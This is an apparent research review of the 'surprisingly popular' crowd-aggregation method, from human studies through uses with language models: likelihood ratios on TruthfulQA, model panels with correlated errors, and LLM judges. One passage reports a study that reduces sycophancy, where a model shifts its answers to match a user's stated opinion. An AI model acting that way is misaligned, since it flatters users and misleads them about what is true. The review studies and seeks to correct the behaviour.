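Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions in four subjects. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked people how confident they were, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

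The largest reported improvement was on state capitals. Three groups, totalling 116 people recruited mostly at MIT and Princeton, judged whether the most populous city in each of the 50 states was its capital. The method made 48% fewer errors than the majority. These questions suit the method unusually well because a city's size is a well-known but misleading clue, and many people know that it will mislead others.

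On 80 general knowledge questions, the method made only 14% fewer errors. Prelec and colleagues had chosen these questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time, which left plenty of room for improvement. But the 39 online workers who answered them mostly predicted that other people's answers would split almost evenly. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of these questions, compared with 22% in the other studies.

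The study of art prices shows that a majority vote among experts can be less accurate than a typical expert. Twenty art professionals, mainly gallery managers, and twenty MIT students judged whether each of 90 works was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of judging correctly, but the majority of professionals was right only 10% of the time. Most of them knew that expensive works are rare and leaned toward the lower price when unsure, so a vote counted this shared knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive.

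For the medical test, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience judged whether skin lesions in photographs were benign or malignant, and biopsies provided the correct answers. In this study and all the others, the method's answers matched the correct ones more closely than the majority's did, after allowing for chance agreement. Since the dermatologists were all specialists, this is evidence that the method can help when experts disagree with each other, as well as when they disagree with laypeople.

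### Later tests on sports and elections

The early results have not carried over well to forecasts. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, by Michael Lee, Irina Danileiko and Julie Vi, reported in 2018 that the method beat every alternative at predicting a season of American football when it used predictions from people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable. The authors later published a corrigendum to fix a coding mistake, lowering the number of correct predictions from 174 to 170 out of 256, slightly fewer than the majority of the same people got right.

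One game shows how the method can go wrong. On average, people expected 20% of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22% did. The method therefore picked the Browns, but the Steelers won. In a group of 50, chance typically moves a 20% share by about six percentage points, so a two-point gap is very weak evidence of hidden expertise.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests and registered their plans in advance. They used a quiz to identify people who knew each subject well.

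| Forecasts and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular method |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Same games, top fifth on quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, all online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Same races, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Same races, highest scorers on quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

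When the forecasters had shown that they knew the subject, the method helped, but only by a few games or races in each test. Relative to the majority, it did worst with people who merely called themselves experts. Forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three tests. The basketball result is closest to the forum problem because many of those fans came from Reddit communities for basketball and sports betting. They averaged 12.6 out of 19 on the quiz, compared with about 3.4 for students.

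Such tests could easily miss a real advantage. When Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents, a majority vote was already right on 86% of questions. With 50 questions and 30 people, the surprisingly popular method was significantly better in only 39% of simulated studies. Forecasting a game also differs from recalling a capital because nobody knows who will win. Some fans may have better evidence than others, but an upset can still make the best forecast wrong.

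### Giving more weight to people who predict well

Other researchers use the predictions to decide whose answers to trust. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) compare people who think a statement is true with those who think it is false, and accept the answer of the group that better predicts everyone's average estimate. In the illustrative Philadelphia example, people who vote no are off by 4 percentage points when they predict the yes vote, and people who vote yes are off by 16, so the same idea favours "no".

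They applied this rule to 89 people's answers about the 50 state capitals, collected by Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*. It made 2 errors, compared with 24 for a majority vote. The rule depends on people who answer correctly also predicting others better, which they generally did. In a separate experiment with about 800 people, telling participants which side had predicted others better improved their judgments more than telling them what the majority thought. A forum could explain this signal to its users more easily than it could explain a formula.

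Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, do not measure how accurate the predictions are. They average people's probability estimates, giving each person a weight proportional to

|own estimate − prediction of others' average estimate|

One method gives people more weight the further their own estimate is from the average they expect others to give, on the theory that a large gap suggests private evidence. Someone who gives a statement a 90% chance of being true but expects others to average 40% gets ten times the weight of someone who says 60% and expects 55%. In a test with 459 people and 500 school science statements, a version that also made the final estimates more extreme beat a simple average by 6.6 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. It was not the most accurate method on the easiest statements, where most people already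 knew the answer.

Martinie and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one by Asa Palley and Jack Soll, which corrects for information that everyone shares. It moves the average estimate away from the average prediction of others by the size of the gap between them. If people give a statement a 60% chance on average but expect others to say 70%, the corrected estimate is 50%. Martinie and colleagues' method scored about 3 to 4 points higher, depending on whether they also made the earlier method's estimates more extreme.

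McCoy and Prelec developed a fuller statistical version of the surprisingly popular method that gives each answer a probability, allows for errors in people's predictions, and can use several questions to estimate each person's expertise. *Whose data can we trust* uses the truth serum's prediction score to find credible survey respondents. These refinements all depend on a link between knowing a subject and knowing what others think about it. That link can fail, since someone who reads a forum often may predict its votes accurately without knowing anything about batteries.

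### When a surprising answer is wrong

The surprisingly popular method can't find knowledge that nobody in the group has. If everyone is guessing, the gap between votes and predictions comes from chance and from people's mistaken ideas about one another, so the method can overturn a majority even though the minority knows no more.

The method also needs reasonable predictions. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) write in *Consensus is Not Verification* that some respondents must know the truth and anticipate the majority's error. In the worked example, though, laypeople's predictions matter four times as much as experts' because laypeople outnumber experts four to one.

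| Share that laypeople expect to say no | Method finds the right answer if experts expect |
|---|---|
| 20% | any share |
| 30% | less than 70% |
| 40% | less than 30% |
| 48% or more | no share is low enough |

If laypeople expect 20%, "no" would still win even if experts believed that everyone agreed with them. The greater danger is that laypeople overestimate how many people know the correct answer. Someone who has seen several engineers complain about the battery myth might assume that half the forum has heard the correction, when most members have not.

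A confident fringe can produce the same pattern as an expert minority. Suppose 5% of a forum believes that a night in the freezer restores an old phone battery. They expect 30% of people to agree with them, while everyone else, having barely heard of the idea, expects 1%. The average prediction is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.5%. The actual share, 5%, is higher, so the method classifies the belief as correct. It would classify the belief as incorrect only if the other 95% expected at least 3.7% of people to hold it.

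The theorem excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how many people would believe in the freezer even if it didn't work. On a large forum, hardly anyone knows how common each odd belief is. Weighting people by the gap between their own estimate and the estimate they expect from others doesn't solve this, because someone who is sure everyone else is wrong gets a large weight. So a researcher who finds a surprisingly popular answer should treat it as a reason to look for evidence, especially if few people gave it.

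People can also deliberately make an answer look falsely surprising by voting for it and predicting that hardly anyone else will. For controversial topics, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by the truth serum's rules, so that a dishonest prediction costs them money.

### What herding does to votes and predictions

In the studies of capitals, art and skin lesions, people answered separately. Forum users usually see earlier answers before giving their own, which affects both what they answer and how they predict others will answer.

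Herding can remove the minority's votes. In an experiment from *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (2011), 31 people answered 200 two-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing earlier participants' answers. Alone, they got 60% right on average. Once they could see earlier answers, a cluster of questions appeared with only about 20% of answers right, because people who didn't know the answer had copied a mistake.

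In the worked example, 38% of people say no, while people predict on average that 23.6% will. If about four in ten of those who would have said no copy the majority instead, and predictions stay the same, the share saying no falls below 23.6%. The method then selects "yes", and the majority's mistake looks like the experts' answer.

A visible tally can also make the predictions useless. Faltings and colleagues assume that rational people adopt a published tally as their starting belief about what others will say. If a forum shows 62% yes and 38% no, everyone can predict those shares. The gap between votes and predictions then almost disappears, and what remains is mostly noise. The same happens in the cascade model once the first two posters agree, because everyone can then predict the next answer.

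If people conform only in public, however, herding could make the method work better. Suppose the right answer is no, and 38% of a thread's readers privately think so, but 95% of the posts say yes. Readers polled in private might predict, based on the thread, that only about 5% of them will answer "no". The actual 38% would far exceed that prediction, so the method would pick "no". This works only if the thread hasn't changed what readers believe, which is a reason to collect answers and predictions before showing anyone a tally, as Lee and colleagues recommend for a future test with sports journalists.

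Forum archives contain answers and votes but almost no predictions of how other people would answer. A poster who begins with "unpopular opinion" makes a rough prediction, but most people never say how many others they expect to agree. To apply the method to an old thread, a researcher would have to ask new people for predictions or estimate them another way, perhaps with a language model trained on many similar threads.

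## Comparing a single model's answer with its prediction of other people's

A language model could supply the predictions that a forum archive lacks. Its training text contains many people's answers to the same or similar questions, so the probability it gives an answer can stand for that answer's share of the votes. For the predictions, researchers have tried using the probability the model gives the same answer without the question, or its reply when asked what most people would say. Neither quite matches the original method, in which each person answered a question and then predicted how others would answer it.

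### Dividing by an answer's usual probability

In the peer truth serum of Faltings and colleagues, people earn a payment only if their answer matches another person's, and the payment is larger if that answer is rare across similar tasks. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapts this rule by treating each answer in a model's training text as one person's report. A response's probability after the question stands for the chance of a match, and its probability after a bare question mark stands for its usual frequency:

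score = P(response | question) / P(response | "?")

To use the method, a researcher needs a list of possible responses and access to the model's probabilities. A program appends each response to the question and multiplies the probabilities of the response's tokens. It repeats this with only a question mark before the response, divides the first product by the second, and selects the response with the highest ratio. The model doesn't write anything, so the right answer has to be on the list.

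One of Goel's example questions is which Dutch city has the government's headquarters. The answer is The Hague, but Amsterdam is larger and better known. The table below uses invented probabilities and adds Leeuwarden, a smaller Dutch city.

| Response | After the question | After "?" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.50 | 0.001 | 500 |
| The Hague | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 1,500 |
| Leeuwarden | 0.01 | 0.000002 | 5,000 |

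Amsterdam is the most probable answer, but The Hague has a higher ratio because the question raises its probability by a larger factor. Unfortunately, Leeuwarden has an even higher ratio, because the name is so rare that almost any mention of the Netherlands makes it thousands of times more probable.

Goel notes that the denominator could use a shortened question, such as "Which city in the Netherlands has the headquarters of Z?" If the three cities had probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.02 after that question, their ratios would be 0.83, 2.0 and 0.5, and The Hague would have the highest ratio. But someone has to write a suitable shortened question each time, and the main experiments used the bare question mark.

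### Results on TruthfulQA and other tests

Goel tested the ratio on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, with base models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families. Each method chose one of the benchmark's listed answers. The middle column shows a common length adjustment, which divides a response's log probability by its number of tokens.

| Model | Most probable response | Most probable, adjusted for length | Highest ratio |
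|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The largest gain was 24 percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Much of that gain was due to the poor performance of the usual method, choosing the most probable response. Random guessing would be right roughly 46% of the time, because an average of 3.47 of the 7.6 listed responses to a question are acceptable. In these four models, the usual method did worse than guessing, and the ratio did 6 to 13 points better than guessing. For the LLaMA-2 models, adjusting for length alone produced most of the improvement.

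The ratio also lost many answers that the model had been getting right. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected 313 wrong answers but replaced 120 right ones with wrong ones, out of 281 that had been right. Results for that model varied widely by category:

| Category | Most probable response | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between people | 4% | 74% |
| Misconceptions | 33% | 73% |
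| Health | 25% | 67% |
| Logical falsehoods | 86% | 29% |
| Politics | 60% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 75% | 8% |

Accuracy rose in 28 of the 38 categories, fell in seven and stayed the same in three. One category that lost accuracy, logical falsehoods, includes questions whose obvious answer is right, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers. In many of the others, the benchmark's right answer is "I have no comment." That answer is fairly probable after almost any question, so the ratio penalises it. Goel suggests requiring a minimum probability or ratio before accepting an answer, but developers would have to tune the threshold.

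Goel also tried two benchmarks without trick questions, to check that the method doesn't just reverse a model's choices. In COPA, a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, and in StoryCloze it picks the right ending to a short story. The ratio changed accuracy on COPA by between −1 and +4 points, and raised it on StoryCloze by 5 to 9 points for all seven models. So the method does more than reverse choices. The ratio must also be correcting something other than popular misconceptions, since those have little to do with how a short story ends.

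### Popular belief or common wording

The logarithm of Goel's ratio is pointwise mutual information, a standard quantity in the study of language that measures how much more probable a response becomes once the question is known. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) used a very similar ratio two years before Goel, for another reason. A model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an idea, including those that aren't on the list of options. When asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub". If the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", that option gets little probability because few people use the phrase. Dividing by the phrase's usual probability compensates for this.

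Holtzman and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 16 sets of questions, most of them unrelated to popular misconceptions. Depending on the model, the ratio was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so the ratio lowered their scores, as it did for "I have no comment."

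They also tried to show that competing wordings cause the problem. They reversed the COPA questions so that the options came first and the model always scored the same final sentence, which removes the competition. They report that ordinary probability then works better, but accuracy rose for only four of the eight models. It stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. Competing wordings probably explain part of the ratio's advantage, but this test doesn't show that they explain all of it.

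The same work suggests why adjusting for length helped Goel's LLaMA-2 models. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens that are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a response roughly indicates how rare its text is. Dividing by length would then be a crude version of dividing by the response's usual probability. If so, most of the LLaMA-2 gain comes from correcting for long or unusual wording.

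The formula supports this reading too. The ratio differs from the ordinary probability only by adjusting for how common the response is without the question. If two responses are equally probable after a question mark alone, the ratio picks the same one as the ordinary method, whatever the public believes.

For the battery question, a model that matches the forum's proportions gives "no" a probability of 0.38 and "yes" 0.62. The ratio selects "no" only if "no" is less than 0.38/0.62, or about 61%, as probable as "yes" after a bare question mark. That depends on how often people write the two words in general, not on what they think about batteries. The method can correct a popular mistake when the mistake is also a common string of text, like the name of a famous city, but it can't identify an unpopular answer made of ordinary words.

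Goel also noticed that a method that gives rarity even more weight, almost ignoring the question, can appear to do still better on TruthfulQA. Goel rejected that method because it would fail elsewhere, but its success suggests that the benchmark's right answers tend to be unusual text. A gain on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a method can distinguish expert views from popular ones.

The models are also old. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023. Goel's paper appeared at a conference in 2025, but its findings describe base models far weaker than today's assistants. A replication on current models would be most informative if the right and wrong answers had the same length and equally common wording, because any method that still beat ordinary probability would have to use something other than rarity.

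### Correcting for famous names in multiple-choice tests

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied a similar correction to more recent models, using an outside measure of popularity, the number of views of each answer's Wikipedia page. In one of their examples, a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, whose page has about a third as many views on their scale.

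The researchers took 12,210 questions from four datasets and had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each. They used these to build several versions of every question, keeping the right answer the same but varying how popular the wrong options were. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Their correction, PopDebias, reduces the probability of famous options. It estimates a bias strength, b, from details such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its preferred option. The researchers fit this estimate on a small set of questions with known answers, by default 10% of the data. Each option's probability is then multiplied by

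1 − b × (option's popularity / popularity of the most famous option)

and the results are rescaled to add up to one. A final step makes the model less confident but normally leaves the order of the options unchanged. The paper works through an example with b = 0.732:

| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.131 |
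| C (right) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.144 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.102 |

The model preferred A, and the correction changes its choice to C. Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy changed as follows:

| Wrong options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Less popular than the right answer, where possible | 43.3% | 45.8% |

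The 32-point gain in the top row is misleadingly large because the right answer in that version is always the least popular option. A program that ignored the question and picked the least famous name would score 100%. The 7-point gain with random options is a fairer measure, though it also benefits from the choice of questions, because right answers in these datasets tend to be obscure. In the largest dataset, more than half have a popularity below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

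The uncorrected scores are also hard to reconcile with a strong pull toward famous answers, since accuracy was about the same whether or not the wrong options were famous. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name may be easy to rule out because it has little to do with the question. They also stress that the models' mistakes in the top row nearly always went to an option more popular than the right answer, but every wrong option in that row was more popular than the right answer.

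Stronger models give better evidence of a pull toward popular answers. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% with random options to 58.7% when all the wrong options were more popular, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. Warning models that popular options might be wrong hardly helped. In four smaller models, it changed accuracy by between −4 and +3 points.

In the study, a name's page views also correlated with Goel's denominator, the probability a model gave that name without any question. The correlation averaged 0.70 across the 22 models. So when the possible answers are names, dividing by that probability partly corrects for fame. But fame is a poor guide to how many people believe an answer, since millions may look up Amsterdam without thinking that the Dutch government sits there. Advice about phone batteries also has no Wikipedia page whose views would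 show how many people accept it.

### Asking the model what people think

A more direct approach is to ask a model both for the answer and for the share of people who would give each answer. This works only if models can predict people's opinions reasonably well. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested a closely related ability. It used a survey in which about 130,000 people in 125 countries said whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and estimated how many others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people thought only 43% were.

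The researchers asked four models to predict the average estimate in each country, which is what the surprisingly popular method compares with the actual vote. By that method, "willing" would be the surprisingly popular answer, though willingness to pay is a preference and can't be right or wrong. The table gives each model's average error in percentage points.

| Model | Given only the country's name | Also given how many people were willing |
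|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

So the best results depended on survey data that nobody would have for most forum questions. With all the available information about each country, Claude did about as well as an ordinary statistical regression. Every model made larger errors for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet. Three models had training data that ended after the survey's publication, so that data may have included the results. Powdthavee and Geiger think memorization explains little of the models' accuracy, partly because swapping the countries' names in the prompt barely changed the errors.

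The weaker models' mistakes would make a minority view harder to find. People underestimated others' willingness by 28.7 points on average, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini predicted gaps of only about 15 and 14 points, even with full information. They overestimated how well people know one another's views. If a model made the same mistake about the battery question, it would predict too many correct answers from the public, and the engineers' answer would no longer look surprisingly popular.

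Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a 3-billion-parameter model's answers and its predictions of other people's answers to try to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what a user believes. They gave the model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion, and had it answer and predict the percentage of people who would say "true". They drew 64 such replies to each question, scored them with the Bayesian truth serum as if 64 people had written them, and trained the model to earn higher scores without telling it which answers were right.

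After training, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when users stated opinions rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without them fell by two percentage points, which could be chance. So the model got better at giving the answer it would have given without the user's opinion, but there is no sign that its answers drew on knowledge they had previously left out. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the same training would also preserve mistaken answers.

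It is also unclear whether the predictions were needed. A version based on the peer truth serum, which asks for no predictions, worked about as well. So did a version that rewarded only the predictions, and the researchers can't explain why. The prompt asked the model to predict people's answers, but the score compared that prediction with the model's own 64 replies, and nobody checked how closely those replies match people's answers. On the same true-or-false test, three of four other models changed little.

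The 64 replies also differ from answers by 64 people, some of whom would have evidence that the others lack. The replies all come from the same parameters and prompt, and they differ only through random sampling. A "no" reply therefore draws on the same information as a "yes" reply, so its prediction of other people's answers adds no information about which answer is right.

### What a gap between the two answers can reveal

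Suppose a model answers "no" to the battery question and predicts that most people would say "yes". The model may have learned both the engineers' view and that most people disagree with it. But the wording of the request could produce the same reply. Asking what "most people" think right after asking for the answer hints that most people are wrong, and a model trained on articles that debunk myths could predict that most people would answer differently whether or not they would.

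The two explanations predict different patterns across many questions. If most people are wrong on 20 of 100 questions with two possible answers, a model with real knowledge might disagree with its predicted majority on 16 of those 20 and on 8 of the other 80. Two thirds of its disagreements would then be on questions most people get wrong. If the prompt alone made the model disagree on 30% of questions of either kind, it would disagree on 6 of the 20 and 24 of the 80. Only a fifth of its disagreements would then be on questions most people get wrong, the same share as if the questions were picked at random.

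Models can also make the opposite error and give the same answer to both questions, as they usually did in the study of common sense described earlier. Asking for a model's "own" view may also reveal nothing specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that asking a model what capable AI agents in general would do predicted behaviour as well as asking what it would do itself.

Even a real gap can change the answer only when the model gives the popular view a higher probability. For example, it might give "no" a probability of 38% but predict that 24% of people would give that answer. The surprisingly popular method would then select "no". If the model already answers "no", a user who wants the engineers' view can take that answer, and the prediction only flags a question on which the public may be mistaken.

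For that to happen, the model must have learned something beyond the forum's split of opinion. If it gave "no" a probability of 38% because 38% of posts say so, and also predicted that 38% of posters would say so, there would be no gap between the two figures to use. To produce a gap, the training text must include other sources, such as manuals and chemistry texts that raise the probability of "no", and surveys or complaints about the myth that show how few people know better. The model also has to keep these two kinds of information separate, so that learning the right answer doesn't make it overestimate how many people know it.

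For the comparison to favor the correct answer, the extra text must also come from people who are right. If people who put old batteries in the freezer post far more than their share, a model could give their belief a higher probability than the share of people it predicts will hold it. Such a gap shows that a view is more common in the training text than the model predicts it is among people, which can happen when either experts or cranks publish a lot.

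A researcher could separate these cases by asking a model the two questions in separate conversations, so that neither reply influences the other, and comparing its predictions with survey results. The test should include questions the public gets right, questions it gets wrong, and fringe beliefs that appear on many web pages but have few followers. If the model's answers differed from its predictions mainly on questions the public gets wrong, and those answers were right, the differences would reflect expert knowledge.

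## Polling many models whose errors are correlated

Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds nothing to what it has learned. A panel of models from different companies might do better, since their training text and post-training differ. If one of them has learned what battery engineers write and the others haven't, the panel could in principle find the right answer. Whether it does depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

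### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how correlated models' errors are, using recorded answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
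|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When developers use one model to grade another, the grader marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders therefore overrate models weaker than themselves.

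People who have never met would also pick the same wrong answers more often than chance, because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting. Kim and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their figures don't show how much of the models' agreement comes from the way they are built and trained.

When models share mistakes, their combined vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without internet access 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer.

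Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, although the models collectively have the answers. Both claims need qualifying. The average model scored 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best. But the vote scored far below the roughly 98% that 15 equally accurate, independent models would have reached by voting.

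The 98.4% figure is poor evidence of collective knowledge. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, for example because they referred to a document the models hadn't received.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Developers often use models as judges to decide which of two replies is better, and many use panels of judges to cancel out individual mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied a panel of ten judges, using five small open models with two prompt formats each. On 1,133 pairs of replies with a reference answer, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.206. The formula for the effective number of independent judges gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5, which matches the 3.51 they report.

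They also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges come from different companies, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their effective number was less than half that of the ten open judges, yet they were right far more often. Ties count as wrong here, which lowers the open judges' figure. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

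Part of the correlation among strong judges may come from mistakes in the reference answers. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and each judge independently makes mistakes on 4.5% of pairs. When a reference answer is wrong, nearly every judge will appear to be wrong. Each judge would then appear to err on about 8% of pairs, and the correlation between two judges' apparent errors would be about 0.43, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. For two judges who are right only 65% of the time, the same faulty answers would produce a correlation of less than 0.02.

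Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference answers, which raised the ten-judge correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But that panel was weak, so the test gives little reassurance about the frontier judges. The same doubt applies to Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more mistakes.

Wrong reference answers can't explain every case in which models share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. On the more robust measures, two models' average errors on a question correlated at about 0.65, so models tended to miss in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference values as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

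Other panels have done no better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes an extreme case. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on the same shares, and their errors correlated at 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

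Such a panel may still contain a well-informed minority. When Hossain and colleagues removed one cluster of judges that tended to err together, the majority of the remaining judges chose the right answer on 104 of the 319 pairs that the full panel's majority had got wrong. But a developer needs some trusted answers to measure which judges err together. On eight sets of factual questions, neither of two filters designed to discount shared errors beat an ordinary majority vote.

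### Agreement when no answer is wrong

Models also agree on questions that have many acceptable answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word replies to 96 simple requests, such as "Name a tree". Oak made up 95% of the trees, and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked for any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

People's answers vary much more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with surveys in which American students had listed examples. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of students, for instance, listed oak first when naming trees. These replies can't be mistakes, so they measure conformity rather than shared error, but they show that a user gains little variety by asking several assistants.

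Asking for a less obvious answer helps only a little. When an earlier version of the panel, with 44 models, was asked to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. Asking for an unconventional answer may therefore not produce a minority view, because models may also agree on what counts as unconventional.

Parikh traced the convergence through training, using open models with a published version for each stage. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the most common answers across the 105 models made up 23% of the base model's replies. Training on worked examples raised this to 54%, and the later stages changed it little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to give one-word answers. The base model already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, so the worked examples mostly strengthened a preference that pretraining had produced.

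### Five ways of combining answers

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether a cleverer rule for combining answers could find the truth where a majority vote fails. Their paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The first version, from February, describes experiments with five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters.

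The models answered 335 two-choice questions: 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 from Com2Sense about whether an everyday scenario makes sense, 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training, and 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For each question, the researchers drew 25 answers from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. In separate prompts, they asked each model how confident it was and what percentage of language models would give each answer.

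They then combined the answers in five ways. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, at a temperature of 1:

| Method | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasts | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single answer | 69.9% | 75.6% | 51.8% | 21.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.9% | 77.1% | 52.1% | 20.2% |
| Most confident answer | 68.7% | 72.9% | 55.2% | 14.6% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 71.2% | 72.2% | 53.8% | 14.6% |
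| Votes weighted by predicted popularity | 66.9% | 69.0% | 48.9% | 22.8% |
| Surprisingly popular method | 72.1% | 75.3% | 52.0% | 25.4% |

No method was consistently better than a single answer, even with all five models pooled for 125 votes per question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. Repeated samples from one model were especially similar, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed a model's most common answer only 2.9% of the time.

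These tests could have missed a useful improvement. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each figure is about nine percentage points. If the surprisingly popular method had removed a fifth of Qwen's errors on BoolQ, roughly the reduction it achieved with people, accuracy would have risen by only six points. The forecasts are also a weak test because single answers were right about half the time, so the models seem to have had no knowledge of these events that any method could extract.

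Some of the Com2Sense results also look wrong. For three of the four models tested on it, single answers were right 52% to 65% of the time, but majority votes were right only 28% to 41%. Both can be true only if at least a third of a model's samples were right even on the questions where its majority was wrong. With votes that close, the majority answer should have changed often between the two temperatures, yet it changed only 1.5% of the time. A scoring fault seems more likely than a failure of voting.

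### When the surprise signal pointed the wrong way

On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues infer that the method can favor wrong answers. But in their appendix, they write that it produced large gains on the same benchmark.

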